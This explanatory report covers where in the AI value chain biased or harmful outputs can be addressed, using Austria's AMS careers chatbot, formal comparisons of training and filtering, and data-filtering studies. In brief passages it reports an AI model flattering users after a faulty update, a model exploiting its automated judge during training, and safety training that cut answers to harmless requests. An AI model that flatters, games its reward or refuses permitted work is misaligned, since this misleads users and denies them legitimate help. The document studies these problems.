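# Where in the AI value chain to address biased or harmful outputs

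## The AI value chain and the kinds of output people object to

An AI value chain is the sequence of organisations and steps that turns data into a model, the model into a product, and the product's outputs into something people read or act on. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns patterns from a very large quantity of text and uses them to produce new text. Image generators learn to produce pictures in a similar way. When such a system produces a stereotype or takes one side in a political dispute, the cause may lie at any of several points in the chain, and the organisation that receives the complaint often did not build the part that caused it.

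The terms "value chain" and "supply chain" overlap, and many writers use them interchangeably. Attard-Frost and Widder (2023) distinguish them in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*. They describe a supply chain as running one way and ending at the consumer, while a value chain also includes what flows back to the makers, such as money, information and knowledge. Complaints about a chatbot are part of that return flow, and they sometimes change the product.

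A careers chatbot in Austria illustrates the whole AI value chain. In January 2024 the country's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), put a chatbot called the Berufsinfomat on its website to answer questions about occupations, training and pay. AMS built it on a model bought from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Users soon found that it gave women and men different career advice. Members of parliament put written questions to the labour minister, whose answers provide an unusually full record of who did what.

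### From data to a model

The chain begins with a model provider, the organisation that trains a model and supplies it to others or the public. The provider collects text and images, much of it from the internet, and filters some of it out before training. These choices determine which languages, periods and communities the model learns from most. In *Fragile Foundations*, Washington (2025) argues that providers have mostly treated this step as an afterthought. Her example is the word "professor", which early models placed closer to male terms than to female ones even though the academic workforce had changed.

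The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The training software presents a passage up to a certain point, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. If the actual next word received a low probability, the software raises it by slightly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. If "nurse" mostly appeared with "she" in that text, the model learns to give "she" a high probability without anyone writing a rule about nurses. That counts as a correct prediction, because the procedure doesn't distinguish a prejudice from a grammatical pattern.

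A pretrained model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions helpfully. Post-training turns it into an assistant by further training it to give replies people prefer. One part is fine-tuning, which changes the weights again by training the model on a smaller, deliberately chosen set of examples. Another common part is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative replies to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the provider trains the main model towards replies that score well. The people comparing replies and the guidelines they follow therefore influence what the model refuses and how it handles contested questions.

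This stage has become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, and less from making models larger. The report also puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which explains why an employment agency would buy one.

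Up to this point, the provider has the widest powers in the chain. It can inspect the data, change the weights and test the result before release. Its main limitation is that it knows little about how other people will use the model.

### From a model to a careers chatbot

A provider can supply a model to other firms in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and answer requests through a programming interface (API), as OpenAI did for AMS, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A provider that hosts the model can still change it or withdraw access. A provider cannot recall weights it has published, and users can then remove safeguards more easily and run the model unmonitored.

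The deployer, here AMS, is the organisation that uses an AI system in a particular product or service. (EU law defines "provider" and "deployer" in its own way.) A deployer can fine-tune the model it has bought, if the supplier permits. It can also change the model's input without changing its weights, usually with a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the deployer places before every user's question, for example to keep to careers and training. Many deployers also supply documents for the model to draw on.

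AMS did not change the weights of OpenAI's model. The labour minister at the time, Kocher (2024), told parliament that the project had used no training data. When someone asked a question, the software searched AMS's occupational databases, then sent the question and the selected material to the model, which composed the reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In a second answer that month, Kocher (2024) added that the software processed about 100,000 pieces of AMS content daily, used several layers of prompts, and had a blacklist for questions outside the permitted subjects.

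Several organisations shared the deployer's role. GoodGuys, a software company, ran the trial version using a product it had already installed for other clients, some of them in tourism. The federal computing centre provided the infrastructure and built the chatbot into the AMS website. The work cost €275,160 up to the end of 2023. One firm can also hold several roles. OpenAI trains its models and runs ChatGPT, so it is both provider and deployer of the same system.

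AMS's department for women's labour-market policy tested the chatbot in December 2023, before the launch, and reported the gendered answers. The contractor looked for solutions, but some problems remained when the chatbot opened on 3 January 2024. Kocher said that a later keyword search through roughly 140,000 user questions found about 5,000 where a gender-biased answer was possible. He said the developers assembled a test set of about 1,000 questions and used it to build a classifier that flags such questions. They also wrote a function that rephrases a question in neutral terms before the software searches the AMS databases, and they added instructions to the prompt. He said that changing the prompt alone would not have been enough. He reported that the bias had fallen but gave no before-and-after figures.

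The step that neutralises the question before the search suggests that some of the bias came from the retrieval software. AMS attributes it mainly to the model. In a June 2026 interview, *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat ...*, Mader, the agency's head of careers information, recalled that AMS had designed the chatbot to answer primarily from its own sources but could not entirely keep out the model's general knowledge. That knowledge included stereotyped ideas about who does which job. The minister had told parliament in 2024 that the design removed any direct dependence on what OpenAI's model had learned in training. Mader's recollection is more believable, since a model has to draw on its training to compose sentences.

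The public had asked the chatbot 159,000 questions in more than 20 languages by the end of January 2024. A user sees one reply and can rephrase the question, complain or look elsewhere. AMS can examine questions and answers in bulk, and its staff now review negative feedback every month. OpenAI receives the text of each request but cannot see what the person does with the advice.

Outputs can also affect people other than the user who asked for them. AMS staff use the Berufsinfomat to prepare for appointments, so a client who has never opened the chatbot may still receive a suggestion that came from it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls such a person a recipient, meaning someone who experiences the effects of an AI system without any part in producing them. Recipients usually have the least information, and may not know that there was a system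 to complain about.

Nobody in this chain sees all of it. As Reed and colleagues describe it, model providers know the limitations of their models but not how others will use them. Deployers tend to be smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model for the settings in which harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best and may know nothing of faults that someone further back has already identified. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, find the same gap where firms modify a model they have bought. Those firms may lack the access they need to find the risks they have added, and the original provider cannot predict every modification. ("Downstream" means nearer to the use of a model, and "upstream" nearer to its training.)

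### Four kinds of problem

The complaints about the Berufsinfomat covered only part of what people object to in AI outputs. Four kinds of problem are worth separating, because a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another.

**Unequal portrayal of groups.** People also object to how an output depicts a group. In *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI*, the January 2024 parliamentary question that prompted the minister's first answer, Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits reproduced a reply that recommended clothing design, photography, graphic design and crafts to a gay man who had given no details of his interests or past work. Researchers call this kind of damage representational harm. It can occur even if nobody loses a job or a benefit, because the output repeats a stereotype to everyone who reads it.

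People get **unequal decisions or service** when they are treated differently despite differing only in sex, origin or some other irrelevant trait. The usual term is allocative harm. The same parliamentary question showed replies to a man and a woman with matching backgrounds. The man, a 27-year-old with a child and two completed apprenticeships, received suggestions such as mechatronics, electrical engineering and warehouse logistics. The woman received inclusive education, social work with children and massage.

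One pair of screenshots proves little, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison many times while changing a single trait. The Next Web (2025) reported that Ivan Yamshchikov and his team gave five popular models user profiles that differed only in gender and asked each what salary to request. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) asked ChatGPT, in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi, what children aged 10 to 16 with typical girls' or boys' names could become. The share of suggestions in science and technology differed widely between the girls' names and the boys'. The largest of these tests, *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), ran several mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal and recorded whether they recommended a man or a woman for a callback. Men did better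 in construction and extraction, and women did better in personal care and service. The most even-handed model, Llama-3.1, chose women 41% of the time. An overall rate like that can still hide large differences within occupations, because an excess of men in one occupation offsets an excess of women in another.

**Slanted treatment of political or moral questions.** Someone planning a career might ask the chatbot whether quotas for women are fair, or whether a trade union is worth joining. Washington objects that a chatbot usually returns one answer, which implies that a definitive one exists, while a search engine returns pages of competing answers. The slant may lie in the reply's conclusion, in which arguments it includes, or in which questions the system declines to answer.

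**Single outputs that are illegal or injurious.** The three problems above concern bias, which often shows only across many outputs. The suggestion of massage, for example, seems fine until it is compared with what the men were told. A harmful output, by contrast, does damage on its own. The preface to Washington's report cites a chatbot for people with eating disorders that gave dieting tips, and a California case in which parents reported that a chatbot had reinforced their son's suicidal thoughts. The gravest examples from image generators are sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material.

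Calling an output biased means measuring it against a standard that someone has chosen. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) defines bias as deviation from a reference, which might be the distribution of the data, the accepted practice of a profession or a social norm. A chatbot that recommends nursing to women in proportion to the number of women who now work as nurses is accurate relative to the data but biased relative to the norm of equal treatment. AMS chose its standard before it had a product, by including gender equality in the chatbot's specification. A provider that sells one model to thousands of customers has no single specification like this to follow. Agreeing on a standard is even harder for political questions, because what counts as balance is often part of the dispute.

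### Lawful and unlawful content

Much of the AI output that people object to is lawful. It is generally legal for a chatbot to repeat a stereotype about gay men, argue for one side on taxation, or give dieting tips that are harmless to most readers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Other material, above all child sexual abuse images, is illegal almost everywhere, regardless of who made it or why.

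How serious an output is depends on who is using the system and for what. A remark that would only be crass from an entertainment chatbot can raise a legal question when a public employment service makes it to a jobseeker, and Lindner and colleagues argued that some of the Berufsinfomat's replies conflicted with Austria's bans on discrimination. Illegal content at least breaks a rule that someone can enforce, but somebody has to decide which lawful content is acceptable, and people who disagree can fairly ask who gave that person the authority.

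### Where to act, and who should

There are three places to act on outputs like these. The first is the model, where OpenAI could alter the data or the training to weaken the stereotype in every product built on the model. The second is the output in use, where AMS, or OpenAI through its interface, could check questions and replies and block or rewrite some of them. The third is public debate, where counsellors, schools, newspapers and other services can give a jobseeker views that do not come from the chatbot, so that a slanted reply is one view among several.

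Each place suits some of the four problems better than others, and different people can act at each one. A provider can affect every product at once but knows little about any of them. AMS knew its users and had a department that spotted the fault, but it could not retrain the model. The jobseeker could ask someone else, but only if she had reason to suspect the answer. Companies, regulators and critics disagree about which of them should be responsible for fixing a problem, and how far public institutions should step in when none of them does.

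## How acting on the model, its outputs and public debate differ

A language model has many possible replies to each request, some more likely than others, and the software draws one of them each time. Training, moderation and pluralism in public debate act at different points in the process that determines what a person reads. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ a possible reply, and $p(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model writes $y$ in response to $x$.

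Training changes $p$ itself. The provider adjusts the weights, and the same request then has a different chance of producing each reply:

$$p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\;\longrightarrow\;p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)$$

Moderation leaves $p$ alone and determines which replies get through. Write $a(x,y)$ for the chance that a filter accepts reply $y$ to request $x$. If the system throws away a blocked reply and has the model write another, the user receives

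$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}$$

The denominator is the share of all replies that the filter accepts. A system can also show a refusal in place of a blocked reply. Each reply $y$ then reaches the user with probability $p(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$, and the user sees the refusal with the remaining probability.

Pluralism in public debate changes neither $p$ nor $a$. It changes what else a person meets. If someone gets a share $w_s$ of what they read on a subject from source $s$, the mix they encounter is

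$$m(y\mid x)=\sum_s w_s\,q_s(y\mid x),\qquad \sum_s w_s=1$$

The sources can be chatbots, newspapers or teachers. For a human source, $q_s$ describes how often it gives each answer. In-model pluralism, where a single chatbot presents several viewpoints, belongs under training or moderation because one company still controls everything the chatbot can produce.

Some remedies change the input $x$. For example, the Austrian employment service rephrased users' questions, and a deployer can edit a system prompt. In practice, these remedies belong with moderation because whoever runs the product can apply them while it is in use.

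### An engineer who is usually "he"

When a user does not mention an engineer's sex, a model might write "he" in 90 of 100 replies and "she" in the other 10. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), a comparison of 22 language models, found that in almost all of them "he" dominated for occupations that employ mostly men, and "she" for those that employ mostly women.

If 90 of a model's replies are stories about male engineers, none of them is wrong on its own, because plenty of engineers are men. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls the pattern across such replies a distributional harm, as opposed to an instance harm such as a slur. A filter that checks replies one at a time cannot catch a distributional harm, however good its classifier.

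Blocking could still force parity, but the filter would have to reject 80% of all replies. It would accept all 10 "she" replies and only 10 of the 90 "he" replies, and it would have to choose those 10 at random, because nothing distinguishes them from the other 80. If the system replaces each rejected story with a new one, the model writes five stories for every one it delivers. If it refuses instead, users get a refusal four times out of five. In general, raising a share from $s$ to $t$ by blocking alone lets through only $s/t$ of the replies, so even a target of 20% women would mean rejecting half of all replies. Rewriting "he" and "she" as "they" would avoid rejecting any replies, but the software would then have to recognise and leave unchanged every story in which the user asked for a man or a woman.

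Training can reach the same result without the waste. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, worked out the mathematics. They separate pointwise constraints, which every output must satisfy, from distributional ones, which fix a proportion across all outputs. For a target proportion, they look for the distribution that meets it while departing as little as possible from the original model. There is only one, and for the engineer it has the form

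$$p^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is 1 if the engineer is a woman and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a number that rises until the target is met. Parity needs $e^{\lambda}=9$, which multiplies the weight of every "she" reply by nine relative to every "he" reply. Blocking 8 in 9 of the "he" replies produces exactly the same distribution, but a filter has to discard replies at every request, while a provider trains the model once and then has to accept an approximation. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a small model that had learned from Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Further training aimed at 50% raised the share to about 36%. Blocking could have reached 50%, but only by discarding 85% of the biographies the model generated.

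They also point out that the usual kind of reinforcement learning cannot enforce a proportion, because it scores each output separately. Rewarding a model each time it calls an engineer "she" won't produce an even split, since the model scores highest by making every engineer a woman.

If a second source has the opposite skew, 10 "he" to 90 "she", someone who uses both equally meets an even mix. Someone who uses the original model four times as often still meets "he" 74% of the time, and someone who uses only the original model meets it 90% of the time. A source with the opposite skew also has to exist. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from Meta, Google and OpenAI for stories about people in 106 occupations. All ten produced a higher share of women than the American workforce has, so a reader who consulted two of them would mostly have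 met the same skew in both.

### Comparing the three options

| | Training | Moderation | Pluralism in public debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before release or at a model update | As each reply goes out | When the person meets another source, if ever |
| What the user can see | Only the changed replies | A refusal, but not a silent redraw | Other sources under their own names |
| How to undo it | Restore the old model, if the provider hosts it | Change the filter or the instructions | Nobody has removed anything |
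| Knowledge of context | Little | The conversation and the product | The person's own situation |
| Typical error | A shift that spreads too far | Wrong calls on single replies | The people who need another view never meet it |
| Who sets the standard | The provider | The deployer, the provider or the law | No single body |

OpenAI's response to a faulty update in April 2025 gives real times for some of these entries. The update, to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was well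 placed to reverse the change because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little to judge it by except the replies. The update had done well in standard tests and the people who tried it had liked it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company thinks a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. Each rating judges a single reply, so users can keep approving replies while the model steadily drifts towards agreement.

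Training tends to shift too much at once, as work on gender clearly shows. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developer published a copy after each stage of post-training. They asked each copy for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's sex. After fine-tuning on example replies, the odds that the person was a woman (the probability of a woman divided by that of a man) were 2.31 times those of the pretrained model. They rose to 2.77 times after training on preferences between replies, and to 3.14 times after a final stage on tasks that software can check. Carpenters and mechanics were still the most likely to be men, and secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women.

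Such a shift can move an occupation closer to parity or further from it, depending on where it starts. If the factor of 3.14 applied equally everywhere, the share of stories in which an engineer is a woman would rise from, say, 10% to 26%, while the share in which a nurse is a woman would rise from 90% to 97%. Gadhia and colleagues could not find the cause in the fine-tuning data, where words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men and mentions of the chosen occupations leaned male.

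Chen and colleagues report the same pattern on a larger scale. In their ten models combined, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men in 5. Yet the ranking of occupations from most male to most female matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched labour statistics. GPT-2 XL, which predates this kind of post-training, put men in 82% of its stories. That comparison is weak evidence about post-training because GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many other ways. The OLMo measurements are better evidence because they follow one model from stage to stage.

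Moderation mistakes are easier to locate. A user who gets an unjustified refusal knows about it and can complain, and the deployer can look up the reply that the filter blocked. Harmful outputs that the filter misses are harder to find, but each is still a single text that someone can inspect.

The options also differ in whose judgement counts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI writes the Model Spec itself, and it affects products in countries and professions that had no say in it. A deployer can write a narrower standard for one service, as the Austrian employment service did when it specified gender equality. Public debate needs no agreed standard, which is an advantage where people disagree, but nobody is responsible for noticing that a viewpoint is missing.

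### A threat, a political summary and an old deed

Training is better suited than output filtering to correcting the pronoun skew, but the reverse is true for threats, because a single delivered threat is enough to cause harm and lowering the average rate is not sufficient. A service that sends ten million replies a day and threatens someone in 1 of every 10,000 would send 1,000 threats a day. Training that cuts the rate a hundredfold would leave 10 a day, and a filter that catches 99% of those would leave one every ten days. The two reductions multiply in this way provided the filter doesn't tend to miss the same cases that training missed. Public debate, such as another viewpoint in a newspaper, does not help the person who received the threat.

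The filter needs to see enough of the conversation to interpret a sentence correctly. Rauh and colleagues give the example "They should all be killed." On its own, the sentence reads as a call for violence, but after a remark about launching experiments that had a bug, it refers to computer jobs.

A one-sided political summary is harder for both the provider and the filter. For example, a user might ask for the arguments about rent control and get four accurate points, all on one side. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) calls this a "consensus illusion", because the narrow selection gives the impression that people broadly agree. A filter that looks for false statements would pass the summary. A filter that looks for missing arguments could catch it, but someone would first have to list the arguments a fair summary must contain. Training the model to give fair summaries raises the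 same difficulty, and whatever is decided then applies to every user.

Pluralism has the strongest case here, since a second source can supply the missing side without anyone deciding what counts as balanced. But it works only if readers look for that second source. Li and colleagues argue that fluent, accurate-sounding answers lead people to check less, so a better chatbot could make a slanted summary more influential. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure the size of this effect.

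In the property-deed case, removing offensive language is a mistake. Many American deeds still contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of particular races from buying or occupying a property. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, and in 2021 California ordered its counties to find and redact them. Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, built a tool for Santa Clara County, which holds more than 24 million deeds, and ran it on 5.2 million pages.

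In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model "de-biased" to avoid racist language may be useless for finding racist covenants in deeds, because the task requires recognizing that language. They did not test such a model, but Surani and colleagues' results from Santa Clara give indirect support. GPT-3.5, given instructions but no examples, missed 22.9% of the covenants, which Surani and colleagues attributed to a probable lack of similar language or tasks in its training. They then fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on annotated deeds, most of which contained covenants. On 739 test pages, the fine-tuned model found 99.4% of the covenants with no false positives.

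A word list produced far more false alarms, wrongly flagging 28.9% of the test pages that contained no covenant. Some of the errors came from misread scans, and others from words such as "white" that are also surnames and street names. When the team ran the fine-tuned model on the full archive, it wrongly flagged some deeds from the 1970s as racial covenants. These deeds contain "fair housing" clauses, which forbid racial discrimination, and the model's training examples had included nothing like them. The team removed most of these errors by discarding results with a model confidence below 75%. In a random check of 200 remaining results, two were wrong.

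If a guardrail (a separate classifier that checks requests or outputs while a system is in use) blocked racist language in general, it would block the tool's correct answers, because they quote the clause. Unlike the county, a provider setting defaults for millions of users does not know this. The county succeeded with a model trained for the task, followed by slow, careful moderation in which its lawyers review every proposed redaction. It also keeps the unredacted originals, which makes mistaken redactions reversible and preserves the evidence that let the team attribute about a third of the covenants to ten developers.

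### Unfairness in models, systems and society

Whether a remedy appears to work depends on where its effects are measured. Raman and colleagues distinguish three levels. Tests at the model level compare outputs across groups, for example by counting pronouns. The system level concerns what happens when an organisation uses those outputs to make decisions. The society level concerns how many such decisions together affect who gets resources and opportunities.

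Speech recognition shows how the model, its outputs and public debate connect. Recognisers make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, which testing the model can reveal. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the errors enter the official record and can influence a judgment. The damage depends on whether anyone checks the transcript, which testing the recogniser alone cannot show. If clinics, employers and police forces adopt similar tools, the same speakers may lose out repeatedly.

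A model can pass its tests while the system around it treats people unequally. In the Austrian careers chatbot, part of the bias seems to have come from the software that searched the agency's databases, and a tester who sent questions straight to OpenAI's model would have missed it. A model can also have a bias that a product's users never see. For example, a programming assistant built on the 90-to-10 model may never write a story about an engineer.

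The effects of the three options can therefore be seen in different places. Testing the model shows the effect of a new training run, but only a test of the finished product shows the effect of a deployer's filter. Neither test shows the effect of a second newspaper on public debate. An evaluator who tests only models will tend to credit training and overlook the other two options.

User reports can also miss pervasive harms because, as Raman and colleagues note, people often cannot recognise them from their own experience. In the engineer example, a user who reads one story about a male engineer learns almost nothing about whether the model favours men. Nine or more men in ten stories would be grounds for suspicion, since a model that chose men and women equally often would produce that result in only about one in a hundred sets of ten, but hardly anyone asks for ten stories. Reports work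 better for threats, because the person affected can see all the evidence on the screen. To detect skews, someone has to examine many replies together.

Even a bulk examination of one product can miss what happens across many products. Suppose ten employers each use screening software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. A qualified applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is one in ten billion if the programs err independently, but one in ten if the employers all use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time. An audit of any one employer would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

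Averages over a whole population can also mislead. If half the public uses only a chatbot that favours "he" by 90 to 10, and the other half uses only one that favours "she" by the same margin, the pronouns balance nationally but every individual sees a skewed mix. A researcher can detect this only by knowing which sources each person uses, and a single provider's or deployer's logs do not contain that information.

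## Changing the model during training

A provider can change a model's replies by choosing the text it learns from, training it on examples of good replies, or rewarding replies that people prefer. Most providers now do all three, in that order.

### Choosing what the model reads

A data filter removes text or images before training starts. The simplest filters use a word list. The filter for the original version of C4, a large collection of web pages, deleted every page containing any term on a public list of obscene words. Anyone can read such a list and see what it does, but a filter that uses one deletes a sex-education page or a victim's account of racist abuse along with the abuse itself, and it keeps a politely worded argument that one race is inferior to another.

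A classifier assesses each passage as a whole. People or a large language model label thousands of passages as acceptable or unacceptable, and a smaller model learns to predict those labels. The smaller model then scores every passage in the collection, and the provider deletes those that score above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold removes more abuse, but also more court reports and novels that only describe it.

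Providers can also rebalance the data by repeating scarce text, sampling less of the plentiful text, or adding new text. A provider might weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" by adding a copy of each sentence with the pronouns swapped. Automatic swapping produces errors in sentences about pregnancy or named people, so somebody has to decide which sentences to leave unchanged.

Language models now write some of the added text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the harm. In one example, the model turned the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was. The event stays in the training data, but the explanation comes from the rewriting model.

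### Showing examples and rewarding preferences

In supervised fine-tuning, the provider trains the model to reproduce good replies to a set of requests. The replies are written by people or by another model. For instance, one might show a careers chatbot asking about a user's interests before it suggests an occupation. These examples don't show the model which of two plausible replies is worse.

Preference training uses that comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the provider fits a scoring model $r$ to people's choices between pairs of replies, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one reply to the other:

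$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training towards high scores usually includes a penalty for moving far from the model the provider started with. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal end point is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the gender correction that Khalifa and colleagues derived. They chose $\lambda$ to reach a target proportion, but nothing fixes the proportions here. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, aims for the same end point but adjusts the model directly from the ranked pairs, without a separate scoring model.

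A language model can make the comparisons instead of people. In constitutional AI, which the American company Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model ranks the replies according to a written set of principles. This costs less than hiring raters, and outsiders can read the principles if the company publishes them. The model still has to interpret words such as "respectful".

### What one developer combined in 2026

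Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how these tools fit together in Beam, a large language model whose weights the company publishes.

The English web text for Beam started at 100.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier, which does not screen for abuse, cut it to 6.7 trillion. Other filters removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and Reflection AI plans to add filters for individual harms.

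For the later stages, the company wrote a hierarchy of principles. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant are at the top, and no instruction can override them. Accuracy and following instructions come next. Helpfulness, which covers style and thoroughness, is a default that applies unless someone asks for something else.

The company produces supervised examples of safe behaviour by putting its safety policy in a model's prompt and having the model write several replies to each request. Another model discards the replies that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Beam then trains on the remaining replies without the policy in its prompt, so it has to learn the behaviour rather than look up the rule. These examples make up only 1.6% of the set used to train Beam's conversational and safety behaviour.

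In preference training, human raters set the standard, but an automated judge scores most of the replies. Every two weeks, raters compared replies to 200–300 prompts and scored them on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone. The company used these ratings to adjust the judge, which scored replies during training. In an early version, the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and its measured quality rose and then collapsed. The judge also gave higher scores to long replies, so the company subtracted a penalty for length.

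During reinforcement learning, safety training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced answers to harmless requests by 10.5%. The company then merged the resulting model with one it had trained for coding and similar tasks, which reversed about half of the gain in refusals and most of the loss in answers. In the company's own tests, the finished Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

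### Experiments with toxic text

Early work tried to correct models already trained on abusive text, rather than remove the text before training. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training made a model less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that prompts could still elicit it.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (a model's adjustable weights), changing the data each time. To filter for toxicity, they used Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1, and compared it with the obscene-word list from C4. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and how well it could learn to recognise toxic text written by others. The results for C4, relative to a model trained on all of it, were as follows.

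| Filter | Data removed | Toxic text written | Toxic text recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 21% | −26% | −2% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 24% | −35% | −2% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 39% | −52% | −5% |
| Reversed classifier, removing the least toxic text | 8% | +16% | +1% |

Filtering reduced abusive output, but the models that wrote the least abuse were also the worst at recognising it. The strictest filter also lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7%, possibly because the model had less training data. The comparison with the word list probably overstates the classifier's advantage, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the output. On a second collection, the Pile, the word list did about as well as the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, though it removed more text.

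They also found that filtering for quality can work against filtering for toxicity. Removing low-quality pages from C4 raised toxic output by 7 to 11%. Books may partly explain this, since they scored well for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Beam uses a different quality classifier, so the same effect may not occur there, but a provider cannot assume that well-written text is harmless.

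More recently, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reported that detoxifying the corpus before training substantially reduced a model's toxicity and hardly affected its performance on other tasks, though its writing became slightly worse.

Those results concern how filtering affects a model's output in general, but most people use models that have also been through preference training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two stages together in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from 0 to 25% of the total. Because the clean text stayed the same, losing it could not explain any difference between the models. They then gave the models prompts about 13 demographic groups and used Perspective to score the replies from 0 to 100.

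Without any correction, the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, scoring 49.5 against 41.4. After DPO it was less toxic, scoring 27.5 against 38.9. A model trained with 20% 4chan text scored 29.3 after DPO, so the larger share reduced the benefit. The 10% model was also less toxic after supervised examples alone (37.6 against 39.3) and with a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased replies (29.1 against 32.1), but by much smaller margins.

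Maini and colleagues found a similar reversal when they measured something different, the share of harmful requests a model complied with. They scored web text for harmfulness, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it, and then trained the models further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken earlier safety training. The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Putting mildly harmful pages back in rewritten form reduced compliance to 33.6%. It fell to 25.1% with added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and to 20.0% with added texts on why such requests are wrong. These results depend partly on the mathematics training, and how well a correction survives further training is a separate problem for anyone who builds on a model.

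One weakness of that experiment is that text with no trace of harm also contains less history, medicine and crime reporting. The safe-only model may have done worse because its training data covered these subjects less, not because it lacked abusive text. Li and colleagues' design avoids this problem, so it provides better evidence on that point.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data but varied when the rewritten pages and refusals were added. The models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe straight after pretraining, before any training on mathematics. When replies were sampled in the ordinary way, the safest models were often those given only safe text for the first 20 to 60% of training, with the rewritten pages and refusals added after that. This agrees with the earlier result but does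 not independently confirm it, since several of the same researchers worked on both studies.

Image generators show another limit of filtering. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images but persisted even when that share was zero. Part of the remaining unsafe output came from the text encoder, which turns a written request into numbers for the image model. When the training set had no unsafe images, using an encoder designed for safety lowered the rate of unsafe output to 9.6%. Filtering the training images does not remove what the encoder has learned, often from data that someone else collected.

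### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked better against dangerous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biology with possible weapons uses from their training data, and the resulting models lacked that knowledge. They asked why filtering succeeds there but does poorly against toxicity.

Their answer separates knowledge from propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, such as the details of a laboratory technique. A model that isn't trained on them has little to reconstruct them from. A propensity is a tendency to do something, such as insult people or comply with harmful requests. It requires no precise information, since a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. A model may even need examples of abuse in its training data to recognise and avoid it.

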